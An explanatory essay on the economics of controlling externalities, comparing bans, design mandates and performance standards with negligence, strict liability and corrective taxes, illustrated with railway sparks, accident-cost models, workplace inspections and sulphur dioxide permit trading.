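# Rules, Design Mandates and Bans Compared with Liability as Ways to Control Externalities

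## Externalities and the instruments that control them

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision or transaction that causes it. A standard example is factory smoke, which dirties the washing of households that neither own the factory nor buy from it. A lamp over a private front door creates a small benefit for others by also lighting the street. Because decision-makers don't bear these outside costs or receive these outside benefits, harmful activities tend to grow too large and useful ones tend to stay too small. Governments have two broad ways of dealing with harmful externalities. They can tell people what to do, through safety rules, required designs and bans, or they can make people pay for the harm and let them decide how, and how much, to reduce it.

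Sparks from steam locomotives have been a stock example in this debate for about a century. A steam engine throws hot cinders out of its chimney, and in a dry summer they set fire to crops, woods and barns beside the track. *Railway Sparks* (Wilde 2019), a history of the English case law, reports that the Liverpool and Manchester Railway was already using spark arresters (wire meshes that catch the cinders) in the 1830s. According to evidence given to Parliament at the time, it did so mainly to protect the cotton bales on its own open wagons. The company bore the loss when a bale burned, but the farmer bore the loss of a burned haystack unless the company chose to pay or a court made it pay.

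### Pigou and Coase

In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou compared what an investor gains from a little more investment with what society as a whole gains. The two can differ when a business serving a paying customer also helps or hurts other people, and it is impractical to charge those it helps or make it compensate those it hurts. Banzhaf (2020) identifies this as the closest of Pigou's several divergences to the modern idea of an externality. Pigou's examples included rabbits from a game preserve overrunning a neighbour's land, motor cars wearing out the roads, and railway engines setting fire to woods.

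A better contract between the business and its customer cannot help here, because the injured people are not parties to it. The state can help, and Pigou thought its most obvious tools were bounties for activities that benefit outsiders and taxes on activities that harm them. He cited the British petrol duty, which paid for roads. A tax equal to the external harm an activity is expected to cause is now called a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax. Pigou did not think taxes and bounties would always be enough. In town planning, for instance, where every building affects many others, he wanted an authority with the power to limit building directly.

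Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this framing omits half the problem. Stopping A from harming B harms A, so the two losses have to be compared. He then considered a case in which the two sides can bargain at no cost, and a third steer in a rancher's herd would trample another $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of it, so the rancher gives up $3 he could have had by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it brings in enough to cover that $3 along with his other costs. The law therefore determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the herd.

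Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it, and a railway that passes hundreds of farms would have to do this with each one. Where bargaining costs too much, the legal rule affects what gets produced. For such cases, Coase listed direct regulation among the alternatives, such as an order to install smoke-preventing devices or a ban on burning coal. He objected to the habit of prescribing a tax, a liability rule or an exclusion zone without first comparing the results.

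### The instruments

The main instruments can be sorted by whether the law acts before or after harm occurs, and whether it dictates conduct or charges for results.

| | Fixes conduct | Charges for results |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm, or regardless of it** | Ban, design mandate, performance standard | Corrective tax |
| **After harm** | Negligence | Strict liability |

Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, divides the timing more finely. The state can prevent an act, for example by refusing to let a nuclear plant operate. It can penalise an act, for example by fining a hotel that has no sprinklers. Or it can impose a sanction only after harm occurs. The refusal and the fine share a row in the table because both apply even if nobody gets hurt.

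The instruments in the top left cell are all command-and-control rules: legal orders that set what an actor must or must not do, with penalties for disobedience whether or not harm occurs. A ban forbids an activity or product altogether, or until a condition is met; a restaurant that may not open before it passes an inspection is under a ban of the conditional sort. A design mandate requires a particular device, feature or method. Parliament wrote one for sparks in 1836, in an Act for a short railway into central London. Wilde quotes the clause, under which every engine had to carry a hood of wire gauze with gaps no wider than an eighth of an inch. (The promoters never built the line.)

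A performance standard, such as a limit on the sparks an engine may emit, sets a result to be reached and leaves the method open. It fits the table a little awkwardly because it concerns results, but it is still an order. The owner pays nothing for the sparks from an engine just within the limit, but an engine that slightly exceeds it is illegal.

Under a negligence rule, a defendant is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts apply the rule after harm occurs, but they still set a standard of conduct, because the judge or jury decides what the defendant should have done, and a defendant who did it owes nothing. English law treated most railways this way. *The Problem of Social Cost* recounts that a company running steam engines under statutory powers was not responsible for fires if it had built the engines with the precautions that science suggested, allowing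 for their cost and convenience, and had used them without negligence.

Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careful. If they pay for all of it, this becomes price-like liability, in which expected payments track the expected harm, so injurers weigh the harm as a cost of their own.

A corrective tax aims at the same effect as liability, but it applies before an accident rather than after, so the state needs different information. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, uses the example of oil tankers. To set the right tax, officials would have to estimate the danger of each ship from factors such as its hull strength and the fisheries along its route, whereas a court imposing liability only has to measure the damage from a spill that has happened.

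### Two railway lines

In 1836 a House of Lords committee had to choose between a mandate and liability for railway sparks. It heard from leading engineers, including George and Robert Stephenson and Isambard Kingdom Brunel. The mesh in spark arresters interfered with the engine's draught, and the committee concluded, in Wilde's account, that no available device would reduce the risk without unduly impairing performance. It therefore proposed, instead of a mandate, that railways should have to pay for fire damage through a short and cheap procedure, expecting that this would lead them to adopt any invention that helped. Parliament did not act on the proposal.

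An invented example of two railway lines through farmland shows what was at stake in that choice. After ordinary running costs, the main line is worth 100 a year to its owner and users, and the branch line is worth 12. Each line causes fires that do 30 a year in damage to farmers' crops. A spark arrester costs 10 a year on either line and cuts that damage to 5. Suppose fares let the owner collect everything the line is worth, so that a line runs whenever its worth exceeds what the owner has to pay out. The figures below give the net value to society, which is the line's worth minus the cost of any arrester and of the burnt crops.

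| Law | Main line | Branch line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Runs without arrester: 100 − 30 = 70 | Runs without arrester: 12 − 30 = −18 | 52 |
| Ban on steam trains | Closed: 0 | Closed: 0 | 0 |
| Arrester mandate | Runs with arrester: 100 − 10 − 5 = 85 | Runs with arrester: 12 − 10 − 5 = −3 | 82 |
| Full strict liability | Runs with arrester: 100 − 10 − 5 = 85 | Closed: 0 | 85 |

With no law, neither owner has a reason to spend 10 to protect other people's crops. The ban stops every fire but loses 85 of net value on the main line. The mandate produces the best outcome on the main line. On the branch line, the owner makes 2 after paying 10 for the arrester and keeps the line open, but the farmers still lose 5, so society is 3 worse off than if the line had closed.

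Under full liability, the owner of the main line would pay 30 without the arrester and 15 with it (10 for the device and 5 in damages), and therefore fits one. The branch owner would also pay 15 with an arrester, but the branch is worth only 12, so the owner closes it. The table omits damages because they only transfer money from the railway to the farmers.

Orders are not inherently inferior to liability. The ban gives the right answer for the branch line, and an official who knew all the figures could also reach 85 by requiring an arrester on the main line and closing the branch. Liability reaches 85 without any official knowing what the lines are worth or what an arrester costs. Shavell argues more generally that the less the state knows about a danger, compared with the people creating it, the stronger the case for waiting until harm occurs, since harm is itself evidence of danger. Conversely,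 if the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of damages will not make the users careful, and there is a case for early prevention.

The same figures can be applied to negligence and a corrective tax. An arrester that costs 10 and prevents 25 of damage is clearly reasonable care, so under negligence both owners would fit one and owe nothing for the remaining fires. The branch line would stay open at a loss of 3 to society, as it does under the mandate, because negligence controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do (the activity level). A flat tax of 30 on each line has the opposite flaw. It closes the branch, but the main line's owner pays the same with or without an arrester and so does not buy one, which leaves society a net gain of 70. A tax that dropped to 5 for a line with an arrester would match the result under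 liability, provided that the tax office knew what arresters could do and checked that the engines carried them.

### What the liability result depends on

Liability gives the best result in this example because every fire leads to full payment. That requires the farmer to notice the damage, trace it to the railway and think it worth suing, and the railway to have the money. (An injurer who lacks it is called judgment-proof.) An arrester reduces the damage by 25, so it pays for itself only if the owner expects to be charged for more than 40 per cent of the damage. The branch line stops being profitable at the same percentage. If the owners expect to pay for less than that, neither fits an arrester, both lines run, and the total falls to 52, the same as with no law. The mandate, with a total of 82, would then be much better, assuming that inspectors enforce it.

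British railways paid far less than the full cost of the fires they caused. The courts developed a defence of statutory authority, under which a company with Parliament's permission to run steam engines did not have to pay for fires it had caused without negligence. Wilde finds that this defence shielded the railways in the vast majority of cases. An Act of 1905 made an exception for crops and farmland, but only for claims of up to £100, later £200, and only if the farmer gave written notice within seven days. Coase took this as evidence that the uncompensated fires in Pigou's example resulted from government action, not from a natural failure of the market. Wilde's history complicates that reading because judges shaped the defence more than Parliament did, though railway interests in Parliament understood its value and helped to keep the later reform weak.

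The example also assumes that the farmers plant the same crops whatever the law is. *The Problem of Social Cost* drops that assumption. Coase imagines a railway that is not liable and runs two trains a day. The service is worth $250 a year, costs $100 to provide and burns $120 of crops. If the railway is made liable, farmers get the market price for a crop whether it burns or is sold, so they plant right up to the track, and Coase supposes that the fire damage doubles. Even a single train, worth $150, would then cost $50 to run and $120 in damages, so the railway shuts down. Without liability, the two trains leave a surplus of $30, less whatever the unplanted strips would have earned. Although the doubling is assumed and, as Wilde remarks, Coase did not work out how a spark arrester would change the result, the example is a real objection to full compensation wherever victims can protect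 themselves at low cost.

A last assumption is that the owner collects everything the line is worth. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer 2009) studies firms whose activity is worth more to society than the firms can earn from it. If fares brought in only 14 of the main line's 100, a liability bill of 15 would close it and society would lose 85. The paper's model also includes courts that make mistakes, so even a safe firm may have to pay for precautions it didn't need, and some safe firms decide not to operate. A regulator who judges designs in advance, and limits the later liability of firms whose designs pass, can then do better than the courts alone, even if the regulator sometimes makes mistakes too.

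## How liability puts a price on harm

In the railway example, each owner faced a yes-or-no choice about a single device, but most precautions come in degrees. A firm can inspect its equipment more often, train its staff for longer or run its machines more slowly. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) builds the standard economic model of such choices from three quantities. An actor spends x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, but by less with each extra unit of care. If the accident happens, it does harm h.

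On average, the activity therefore costs society x + p(x)h, the spending on care plus the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability). The best level of care minimizes this sum. Past some point, another unit of care costs more than the expected harm it prevents, so the best level is usually below the safest one available.

Under strict liability with full damages, the actor spends x on care and pays damages of h with probability p(x). Its expected cost is x + p(x)h, which equals society's expected cost, so the level of care that minimizes the actor's cost also minimizes society's.

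### Two firms

Suppose that p(x) = 1/(1 + x). A firm that spends nothing on care is then certain to have an accident during the year, and one that spends 1 has a 50 percent chance. An accident at Firm A would cause harm of 36, and one at Firm B would cause harm of 196.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Total cost, Firm A (h = 36) | Total cost, Firm B (h = 196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36 | 196 |
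| 2 | 1/3 | 14 | 67.3 |
| 5 | 1/6 | **11** | 37.7 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 12.6 | 28.6 |
| 13 | 1/14 | 15.6 | **27** |
| 19 | 1/20 | 20.8 | 28.8 |

The total is lowest where one more unit of care reduces expected harm by one unit. With this formula, that is where 1 + x equals the square root of h. For Firm A the root is 6, so the best care is 5, the expected harm is 6 and the total is 11. For Firm B the root is 14, so the best care is 13, the expected harm is 14 and the total is 27.

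Strict liability leads each firm to its own figure, and, as with the railway lines, no official has to know either figure. But the firms need a fair idea of their own risks. If Firm B believed that an accident would do harm of 36, it would spend 5, and liability would not correct the mistake until the first accident.

### Negligence and the amount of activity

A negligence rule can produce the same care. Suppose the courts decide that reasonable care for Firm A means spending 5. Firm A has no reason to spend more, because it owes nothing once it spends 5. If it spent 4, it would be liable, and its expected cost would rise from 5 to 11.2. J. P. Brown first proved in 1973 that both rules lead to the best level of care when courts set the standard correctly.

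Setting the standard of care correctly takes much more information than measuring the harm does. The court has to observe the care the firm took and work out the care it should have taken, which requires knowing what precautions cost and how well they work. If the court sets Firm A's standard at 2, the firm spends 2 and the total cost rises to 14. If the court sets it at 9, the firm spends 9, because spending 5 and accepting liability would bring its total expected cost to 11. The firm would prefer to be negligent only if the standard were above 11. Shavell shows that firms also tend to take extra care as a margin of safety when they cannot predict how a court will judge their conduct.

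As the branch line example showed, negligence also does nothing to limit the activity level. Firm A spends 5, and its victims bear the other 6. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of a motorist who always drives with due care and so never has to pay for hitting a pedestrian. This motorist will drive on a whim, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Careful taxi drivers don't pay for accidents either, so competition keeps fares below the full cost of a ride, and passengers take too many rides.

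To see the size of the error, suppose Firm A's figures apply to each job it takes on, and it can choose among jobs worth 20, 14, 8 and 4. Under strict liability each job costs the firm 11, so it takes the first two. Under negligence each job costs only 5, so it also takes the job worth 8, and society loses 3. A court could rule that taking the third job was itself unreasonable, but it would have to know what every job was worth.

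Negligence is nonetheless the dominant rule in practice. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. The model offers some support for that division, since the excess activity does the most damage where expected harm remains high even after proper care.

### The search for safer methods

A court can hold firms only to precautions that it knows about and can check. Suppose one of Firm B's engineers invents a method that would cost 3 a year and halve the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the firm adopts the method because it saves 7 in expected damages. Under negligence, Firm B already owes nothing, so it would gain nothing by spending the 3 unless the courts learned of the method and added it to the standard. Negligence therefore encourages firms to look for cheaper ways to meet the existing standard but gives them little reason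 to look for ways to exceed it.

Courts may make this worse by favoring what is familiar. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) reviews an argument by Parchomovsky and Stein that courts judge care largely by industry custom, which puts a firm at risk for trying something new even if it is safer. The paper also cites an experiment by Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new products with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

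Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it followed industry custom. It still isn't fully rewarded for research into safer methods, because it saves on its own accidents but gains nothing from the accidents its competitors avoid by copying its method.

### The victim's share of the problem

If victims can also take precautions, plain strict liability gives them no financial reason to do so, because they recover their whole loss either way. Coase's farmers, for example, planted right up to the track once the railway had to pay for the damage.

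The traditional legal answer is the defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim who failed to take reasonable care recovers nothing. In the model, victims then take care to protect their claims, and injurers take care because they expect to pay. A milder version, comparative negligence, divides the loss when both sides were careless. Under either rule, the court has to decide how careful the victim should have been, so strict liability loses some of its advantage of needing little information.

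The defence also does not limit the victims' activity level. Under strict liability with this defence, pedestrians cross the road carefully but walk too many miles beside traffic, while under negligence motorists drive too many miles. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose the right amount of activity, but damages only move the loss from one side to the other. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain.

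One solution is to make injurers pay the state and leave victims to bear their own losses. Victims would then gain nothing by suing, so officials would have to find the injurers.

### Liability and the corrective tax

A corrective tax also goes to the state and does not compensate the victim. The firm pays it every year, whether or not an accident happens. If Firm A takes the best level of care, it would pay 6 every year under a tax, or 36 about one year in six under liability. Firm B would pay 14 every year or 196 about one year in fourteen. Each firm's average payment is the same either way, but a firm that could never pay 196 at once might be able to pay 14 a year.

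To charge 6 and 14, however, the tax office has to estimate each firm's expected harm, as with the oil tankers. In comparing the two instruments, Shavell assumes that officials can observe only how much of an activity each firm carries out, such as how much oil it ships. The best tax they can then set is the average expected harm per unit. This discourages the safest firms too much and the most dangerous too little. Like the flat tax on the railway lines, it also gives no firm a reason to take precautions such as hiring a pilot boat.

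Liability requires someone to prove who caused the harm. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If a factory's emissions cause 40 per cent of the cases of an illness nearby, and nobody can tell which ones, the factory pays for none of them, but at 60 per cent it pays for all of them. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm, which makes expected payments match expected harm if the court can estimate that probability.

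In Shavell's model, liability does better than the tax once the chance that victims sue is high enough. The tax does better if all the injurers are about equally dangerous. He suggests that air pollution may suit a tax, because a tonne of a given pollutant does similar damage whoever emits it and victims can rarely trace it. Oil spills and crane accidents suit liability, because some ships and cranes are much more dangerous than others and it is usually clear who caused the harm. In the model, the best combination of the two is full liability for everyone who is sued, plus a smaller tax to cover the harm for which nobody sues.

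### Errors in damages

The analysis above assumes that damages equal the harm, but random errors in awards do little to weaken the incentive to take care. If courts award Firm A's victims 72 half the time and nothing the other half, the firm still expects to pay 36 per accident and, if it is indifferent to risk, still spends 5 on care.

Consistent errors matter more, though in this model moderate errors in care add little to the total cost. If courts always awarded half the true harm, Firm A would cut its care to about 3.2, and the total cost would rise only from 11 to 11.7. Awards of double the harm would lead to too much care and the same total cost. Awards of a quarter of the harm or four times the harm would raise the total to 14. The effect on activity can be larger. At half damages, a job costs Firm A about 7.5, so it would accept the job worth 8 even though the job costs society 11.7.

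Some losses, such as a life or a family photograph album, are hard to value because they have no market price. Courts have tended to base damages for a death on the victim's lost future earnings, which produces low awards for children and the elderly. Shavell argues that such awards deter too little, even if they are reasonable as insurance, since a child's death usually doesn't increase the parents' need for money. Raising the award would improve deterrence but give the parents more insurance than they would have chosen to buy. He proposes that the injurer also pay a fine to the state, so that the deterrent no longer depends on what the victim receives.

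### The cost of litigation

Moving money from injurers to victims through the courts is expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, find that for each dollar victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend an average of more than a dollar on legal expenses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), a business lobby that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, put the cost of the whole American tort system (the law of civil wrongs, including accidents) at $443 billion in 2020. Plaintiffs received 53 cents of each dollar, which implies almost 90 cents of other costs for each dollar received, not far from the academic estimates. But more than half of the $443 billion is compensation, which is a transfer and not a loss to society.

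Legal costs also distort prices. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a product that costs $10 to make and causes its buyer an average of $1 in harm. If each side spends 40 cents per unit on litigation, the product in effect costs the buyer $11.80. Someone who values it at $11.50 doesn't buy it, although production and harm together cost only $11.

Whether litigation is worth its cost depends on how many accidents it prevents. Shavell gives an example in which harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts the risk to 1 per cent. A lawsuit costs 200. If victims always sued, the injurer would take care, and the expected total, including the occasional lawsuit, would be 4 instead of 100. But no victim will spend 200 to recover 100, so the injurer can ignore the threat. There may instead be too many lawsuits over road accidents, which account for about half of American tort litigation.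 Drivers already have strong reasons to avoid a crash, including their own safety, so much of that litigation could be wasteful. Victims decide whether to sue by comparing their own costs with their expected award, and neither figure measures how much a lawsuit deters accidents.

### Whether liability drives out useful products

Critics also argue that liability makes firms withdraw useful products or stop developing new ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* says that liability sometimes encourages new safety measures, but that large and unpredictable awards most burden new products with uncertain risks, including some that would have reduced accidents.

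Polinsky and Shavell present the most detailed evidence for this side. American makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on defending and paying liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had been falling for decades, and it fell more slowly after liability expanded. Sales dropped from 17,811 aircraft in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later, which the manufacturers blamed on price increases caused by liability. Lawsuits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine did not change, but its price rose twenty-fold and over a million fewer preschool children received it.

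These figures are weaker evidence about safety than about price. A national accident rate has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the lawsuits. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* reports that there are generally no data showing how liability affects the care people take. A fall in sales can be the right result, as when the branch railway line closed once its owner had to pay for the fires. Liability more clearly did damage in the case of the vaccine, because vaccinated children also protect others from infection. The manufacturer had to pay for injuries but could not charge for that protection, the situation Schwartzstein and Shleifer modelled.

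The aircraft and vaccine cases also involve a firm's own customers, who can refuse to buy a product they think is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability adds little for widely sold products, whose safety customers and regulators already watch. They consider the case for liability stronger when the victims are strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because strangers have no purchases to withhold. Externalities are harms to strangers. American product liability is also an imperfect test of strict liability, because a design claim usually depends on whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence standard.

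The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research and development. In 2017 Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability, apparently because doctors there had less reason to want safer equipment.

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that liability severely reduced innovation in another part of the industry, medical implants. After Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer, and large chemical companies began to stop selling materials to makers of implants of all kinds. Patenting of implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants,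 the products at the centre of the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, before counting any gain in safety. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. The suppliers earned little from implants and did not control their design, so when faced with liability they had a strong reason to leave the market and little opportunity to make the implants safer.

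Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had a narrower effect. In their later study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major set of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to market a new device in the affected product category. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. They found no decline in other product categories or in the firms' patenting. The devices firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than the earlier ones.

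## How safety rules, design mandates and bans work, and what they cost

Officials who control a risk through rules, mandates or bans have to do most of their work before any accident happens. They have to learn about the risk, choose a standard, check whether firms meet it and punish those that don't. A court applying strict liability can instead wait for an accident and then measure the damage.

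Faure, Visscher and Weber (2021), in *Smart Instrument Mixes to Deal with Legal but Unhealthy Products and Services*, point out that government can study a hazard once and share the results with everyone. Separate firms would repeat each other's research, or skip it because competitors could copy the findings. But writing standards and inspecting workplaces costs money every year, even if no accident would have happened without them.

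### Inspection and punishment

A fine for breaking a rule can be much smaller than damages because it doesn't depend on an accident. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can penalise the firm for using the tank, or wait until the tank ruptures. In the accident model, if Firm B spent only 5 on care, a penalty of 33 every year would cost it as much on average as damages of 196 about one year in six. The yearly penalty would be easier to pay, as a yearly tax would be.

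A firm that cares only about money obeys a rule when

chance of detection × penalty > cost of complying.

If officials require Firm A to spend 5 on care and inspect it one year in ten, the fine has to exceed 50. That is more than the harm from one of its accidents (36), because the fine has to make up for the nine years without an inspection. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, puts the deterrent effect of a $1,000 fine at about $100 if the chance of conviction is one in ten.

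A fine that only just meets this condition makes a firm comply even when compliance costs more than the harm it prevents. Polinsky and Shavell's formula instead sets the best fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection, which makes a rule work much like a price. Firm A adds 30 to expected harm by spending nothing instead of 5, so with inspections one year in ten the fine is 300. The firm then complies, because spending 5 saves it an expected 30 in fines. A firm that had to spend 40 to prevent the same harm would break the rule and pay the fine when caught, and society would be better off because the precautions cost more than the harm.

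Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the state could, in principle, save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily, because inspectors are expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing. But offenders can pay only so much, and severe penalties for small offences leave nothing extra to deter large ones. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

Inspectors' mistakes also weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose the fine is 1,000 and each firm is inspected one year in ten. If inspectors make no mistakes, a firm that breaks the rule expects to pay 100 a year, and a firm that complies pays nothing. If they miss a fifth of the violators they inspect and wrongly cite a tenth of the compliant firms, a violator expects to pay 80 a year and a compliant firm 10, so complying saves only 70.

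American workplace safety law falls far short of the compliance condition, at least on average. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, or OSHA (2026), can fine an employer at most $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. According to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, which wants stronger enforcement, OSHA has enough federal inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991, and its average penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in the 2025 fiscal year (EHS Today, *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*). If OSHA chose workplaces at random, an employer would expect to pay about $24 a year for one serious violation, and only $867 a year for a wilful violation that drew the maximum fine.

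Real inspections are not spread so evenly, and one visit can lead to several fines. Even so, these sums are too small to explain why a profit-seeking employer would install expensive safety equipment.

### What inspections achieve

Yet inspections seem to reduce injuries. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied high-injury industries in California, where the state's safety agency picked some workplaces for inspection at random. They used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had no inspection. They counted injuries by claims for workers' compensation, under which employers pay fixed benefits for work injuries regardless of fault.

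After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 per cent and the cost of claims by 26 per cent relative to the comparison firms. The researchers found no change in sales, employment, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival.

The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region. This means the study was not a full randomised experiment, despite its title. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as moderate for this reason, though it noted that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

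Later work on a federal programme supports the finding. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied inspections OSHA had allocated at random and found that each prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

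One likely reason for the effect is that injuries already cost employers money. The cost of complying in the condition above is net of any savings, and a machine guard that reduces compensation claims may recover part of its cost. An inspection may also alert managers to hazards they had overlooked. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress about the California study, said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

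Both studies compare inspected firms with uninspected firms under the same safety rules, so they measure the effect of an inspection rather than the effect of the rules. They are good evidence that enforcement makes existing rules work better, but they can't show whether each rule is worth what it costs.

### The cost of uniformity

Officials rarely know enough to write a separate rule for every firm. The accident model illustrates the loss from applying a single rule to its two firms, which have harms of 36 and 196 and an accident risk of 1/(1 + x).

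| Required care | Total cost, Firm A | Total cost, Firm B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own best (5 and 13) | 11 | 27 | **38** |
| 5 for both | 11 | 37.7 | 48.7 |
| 9.8 for both | 13.1 | 28 | **41.1** |
| 13 for both | 15.6 | 27 | 42.6 |

With a common standard of x, the combined cost is 2x + 232/(1 + x), where 232 is the sum of the two harms. The average harm is 116, and the combined cost is lowest when 1 + x equals the square root of that average, so x is about 9.8. Firm A then spends almost twice as much as it should and Firm B spends about a quarter less than it should. The combined cost is 3.1 higher than if each firm took the level of care that was best for its own case.

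That loss is small compared with the cost of having no rule. If neither firm spent anything on care, the combined cost would be 232, so the best single standard achieves more than 98 per cent of the possible saving. Officials need to know only the average harm and how well care works to find that standard.

The loss grows as firms become less alike. With the average harm unchanged, a common standard would waste only 0.1 if the two harms were 100 and 132, but almost 9 if they were 4 and 228. Officials can reduce the waste by sorting firms into classes, but this requires more information and gives each firm a reason to argue that it belongs in the most lenient class.

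Like a negligence rule, a standard of care also does nothing to limit the activity level.

### Required designs and required results

Officials can check compliance with a design mandate more easily than with any other kind of rule. They can see whether an engine has a wire hood and measure the gaps in the mesh. A small firm also learns from the mandate exactly what to buy, which is useful if it knows less about the danger than the officials do.

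A design mandate can stay in force after the device it requires has gone out of date. Suppose a mandate makes Firm B spend 13 on a device that cuts its risk of an accident to one in fourteen, and one of its engineers then finds an equally safe method that costs 6. The firm has to keep spending 13 until officials change the rule. A performance standard that allowed any method with a risk of one in fourteen or less would let the firm switch and save 7. As under negligence, neither rule gives the firm a reason to reduce its risk further.

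Design rules can also lead firms and agencies to focus on compliance instead of prevention. A firm can pass every inspection while leaving a serious hazard in place because no rule covers it, and an agency can count its own activity more easily than the harm it prevents. Stigler gives the example of the Federal Trade Commission's work on the labelling of furs and textiles. In the 1966 fiscal year, the agency inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overheads. Stigler thought it had no way to measure whether this was too much enforcement or too little.

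Performance standards avoid much of this, but only where officials can measure results. They cannot observe a one-in-fourteen risk directly. If Firm B's true risk were twice the limit, it would still have about a 12 per cent chance of going 14 years without an accident. For rare accidents, regulators therefore have to test something related to safety, such as how well a tank withstands pressure, or else prescribe the design.

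Even a result that seems easy to measure may need new instruments. American officials used to estimate power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the gas that causes most acid rain, from the fuel the plants burned. Continuous monitors in the chimneys later replaced these estimates, and their readings for 1995 were about 7 per cent higher, according to Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*.

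### Scrubbers and tradable permits

Sulphur dioxide is an unusually good case for comparing a mandate, a performance standard and a price. A coal-fired plant can reduce its emissions by burning coal with less sulphur or by installing a scrubber, a large and expensive machine that removes the gas from the exhaust.

In the late 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was drafting new limits for future coal plants. According to Resources' *Environmental Rule Making in Action*, the main dispute was over whether a plant should get credit for using cleaner coal. The strictest proposal would have required practically every plant to remove 85 per cent of the sulphur, however little its coal contained. The rules in force from 1978 effectively required scrubbers on new coal plants, so they were in practice a design mandate, although the law called them performance standards.

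They also applied only to new plants. In their book on the rule, Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler warned that utilities would put off building expensive new plants and keep old, dirtier ones running. *Political Pollution*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, repeats the warning.

In 1990 Congress instead set a national cap that would eventually limit emissions to 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. It gave the existing plants permits, each allowing one ton, and a plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits to one that could not. The cap was still mandatory, but trading put a price on every ton. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different caps. Congress chose the level largely by judging where further cuts would become much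 more expensive.

Carlson and colleagues modelled the yearly cost of meeting the cap in 2010 in three ways, in 1995 dollars.

| Policy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Compulsory scrubbers | $2.6 billion |
| Same emission rate for every plant | $1.82 billion |
| Permits, with every worthwhile trade made | $1.04 billion |

Half of the $1.6 billion saving comes from replacing the mandate with a uniform performance standard, without any permit trading. Hancevic used a different model for 1995–2005 and found that permits saved $14.8 billion compared with compulsory scrubbers and $4.7 billion compared with a uniform standard, so about two-thirds of the saving in that estimate comes from dropping the mandate.

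The freedom to choose a method mattered so much because low-sulphur coal became cheaper to use. After the federal government deregulated railway freight in 1976 and 1980, the cost of shipping this coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half. Engineers also found cheap ways to burn it in boilers designed for other coal. Schmalensee and Stavins note that a scrubber mandate might have prevented utilities from taking advantage of these lower costs.

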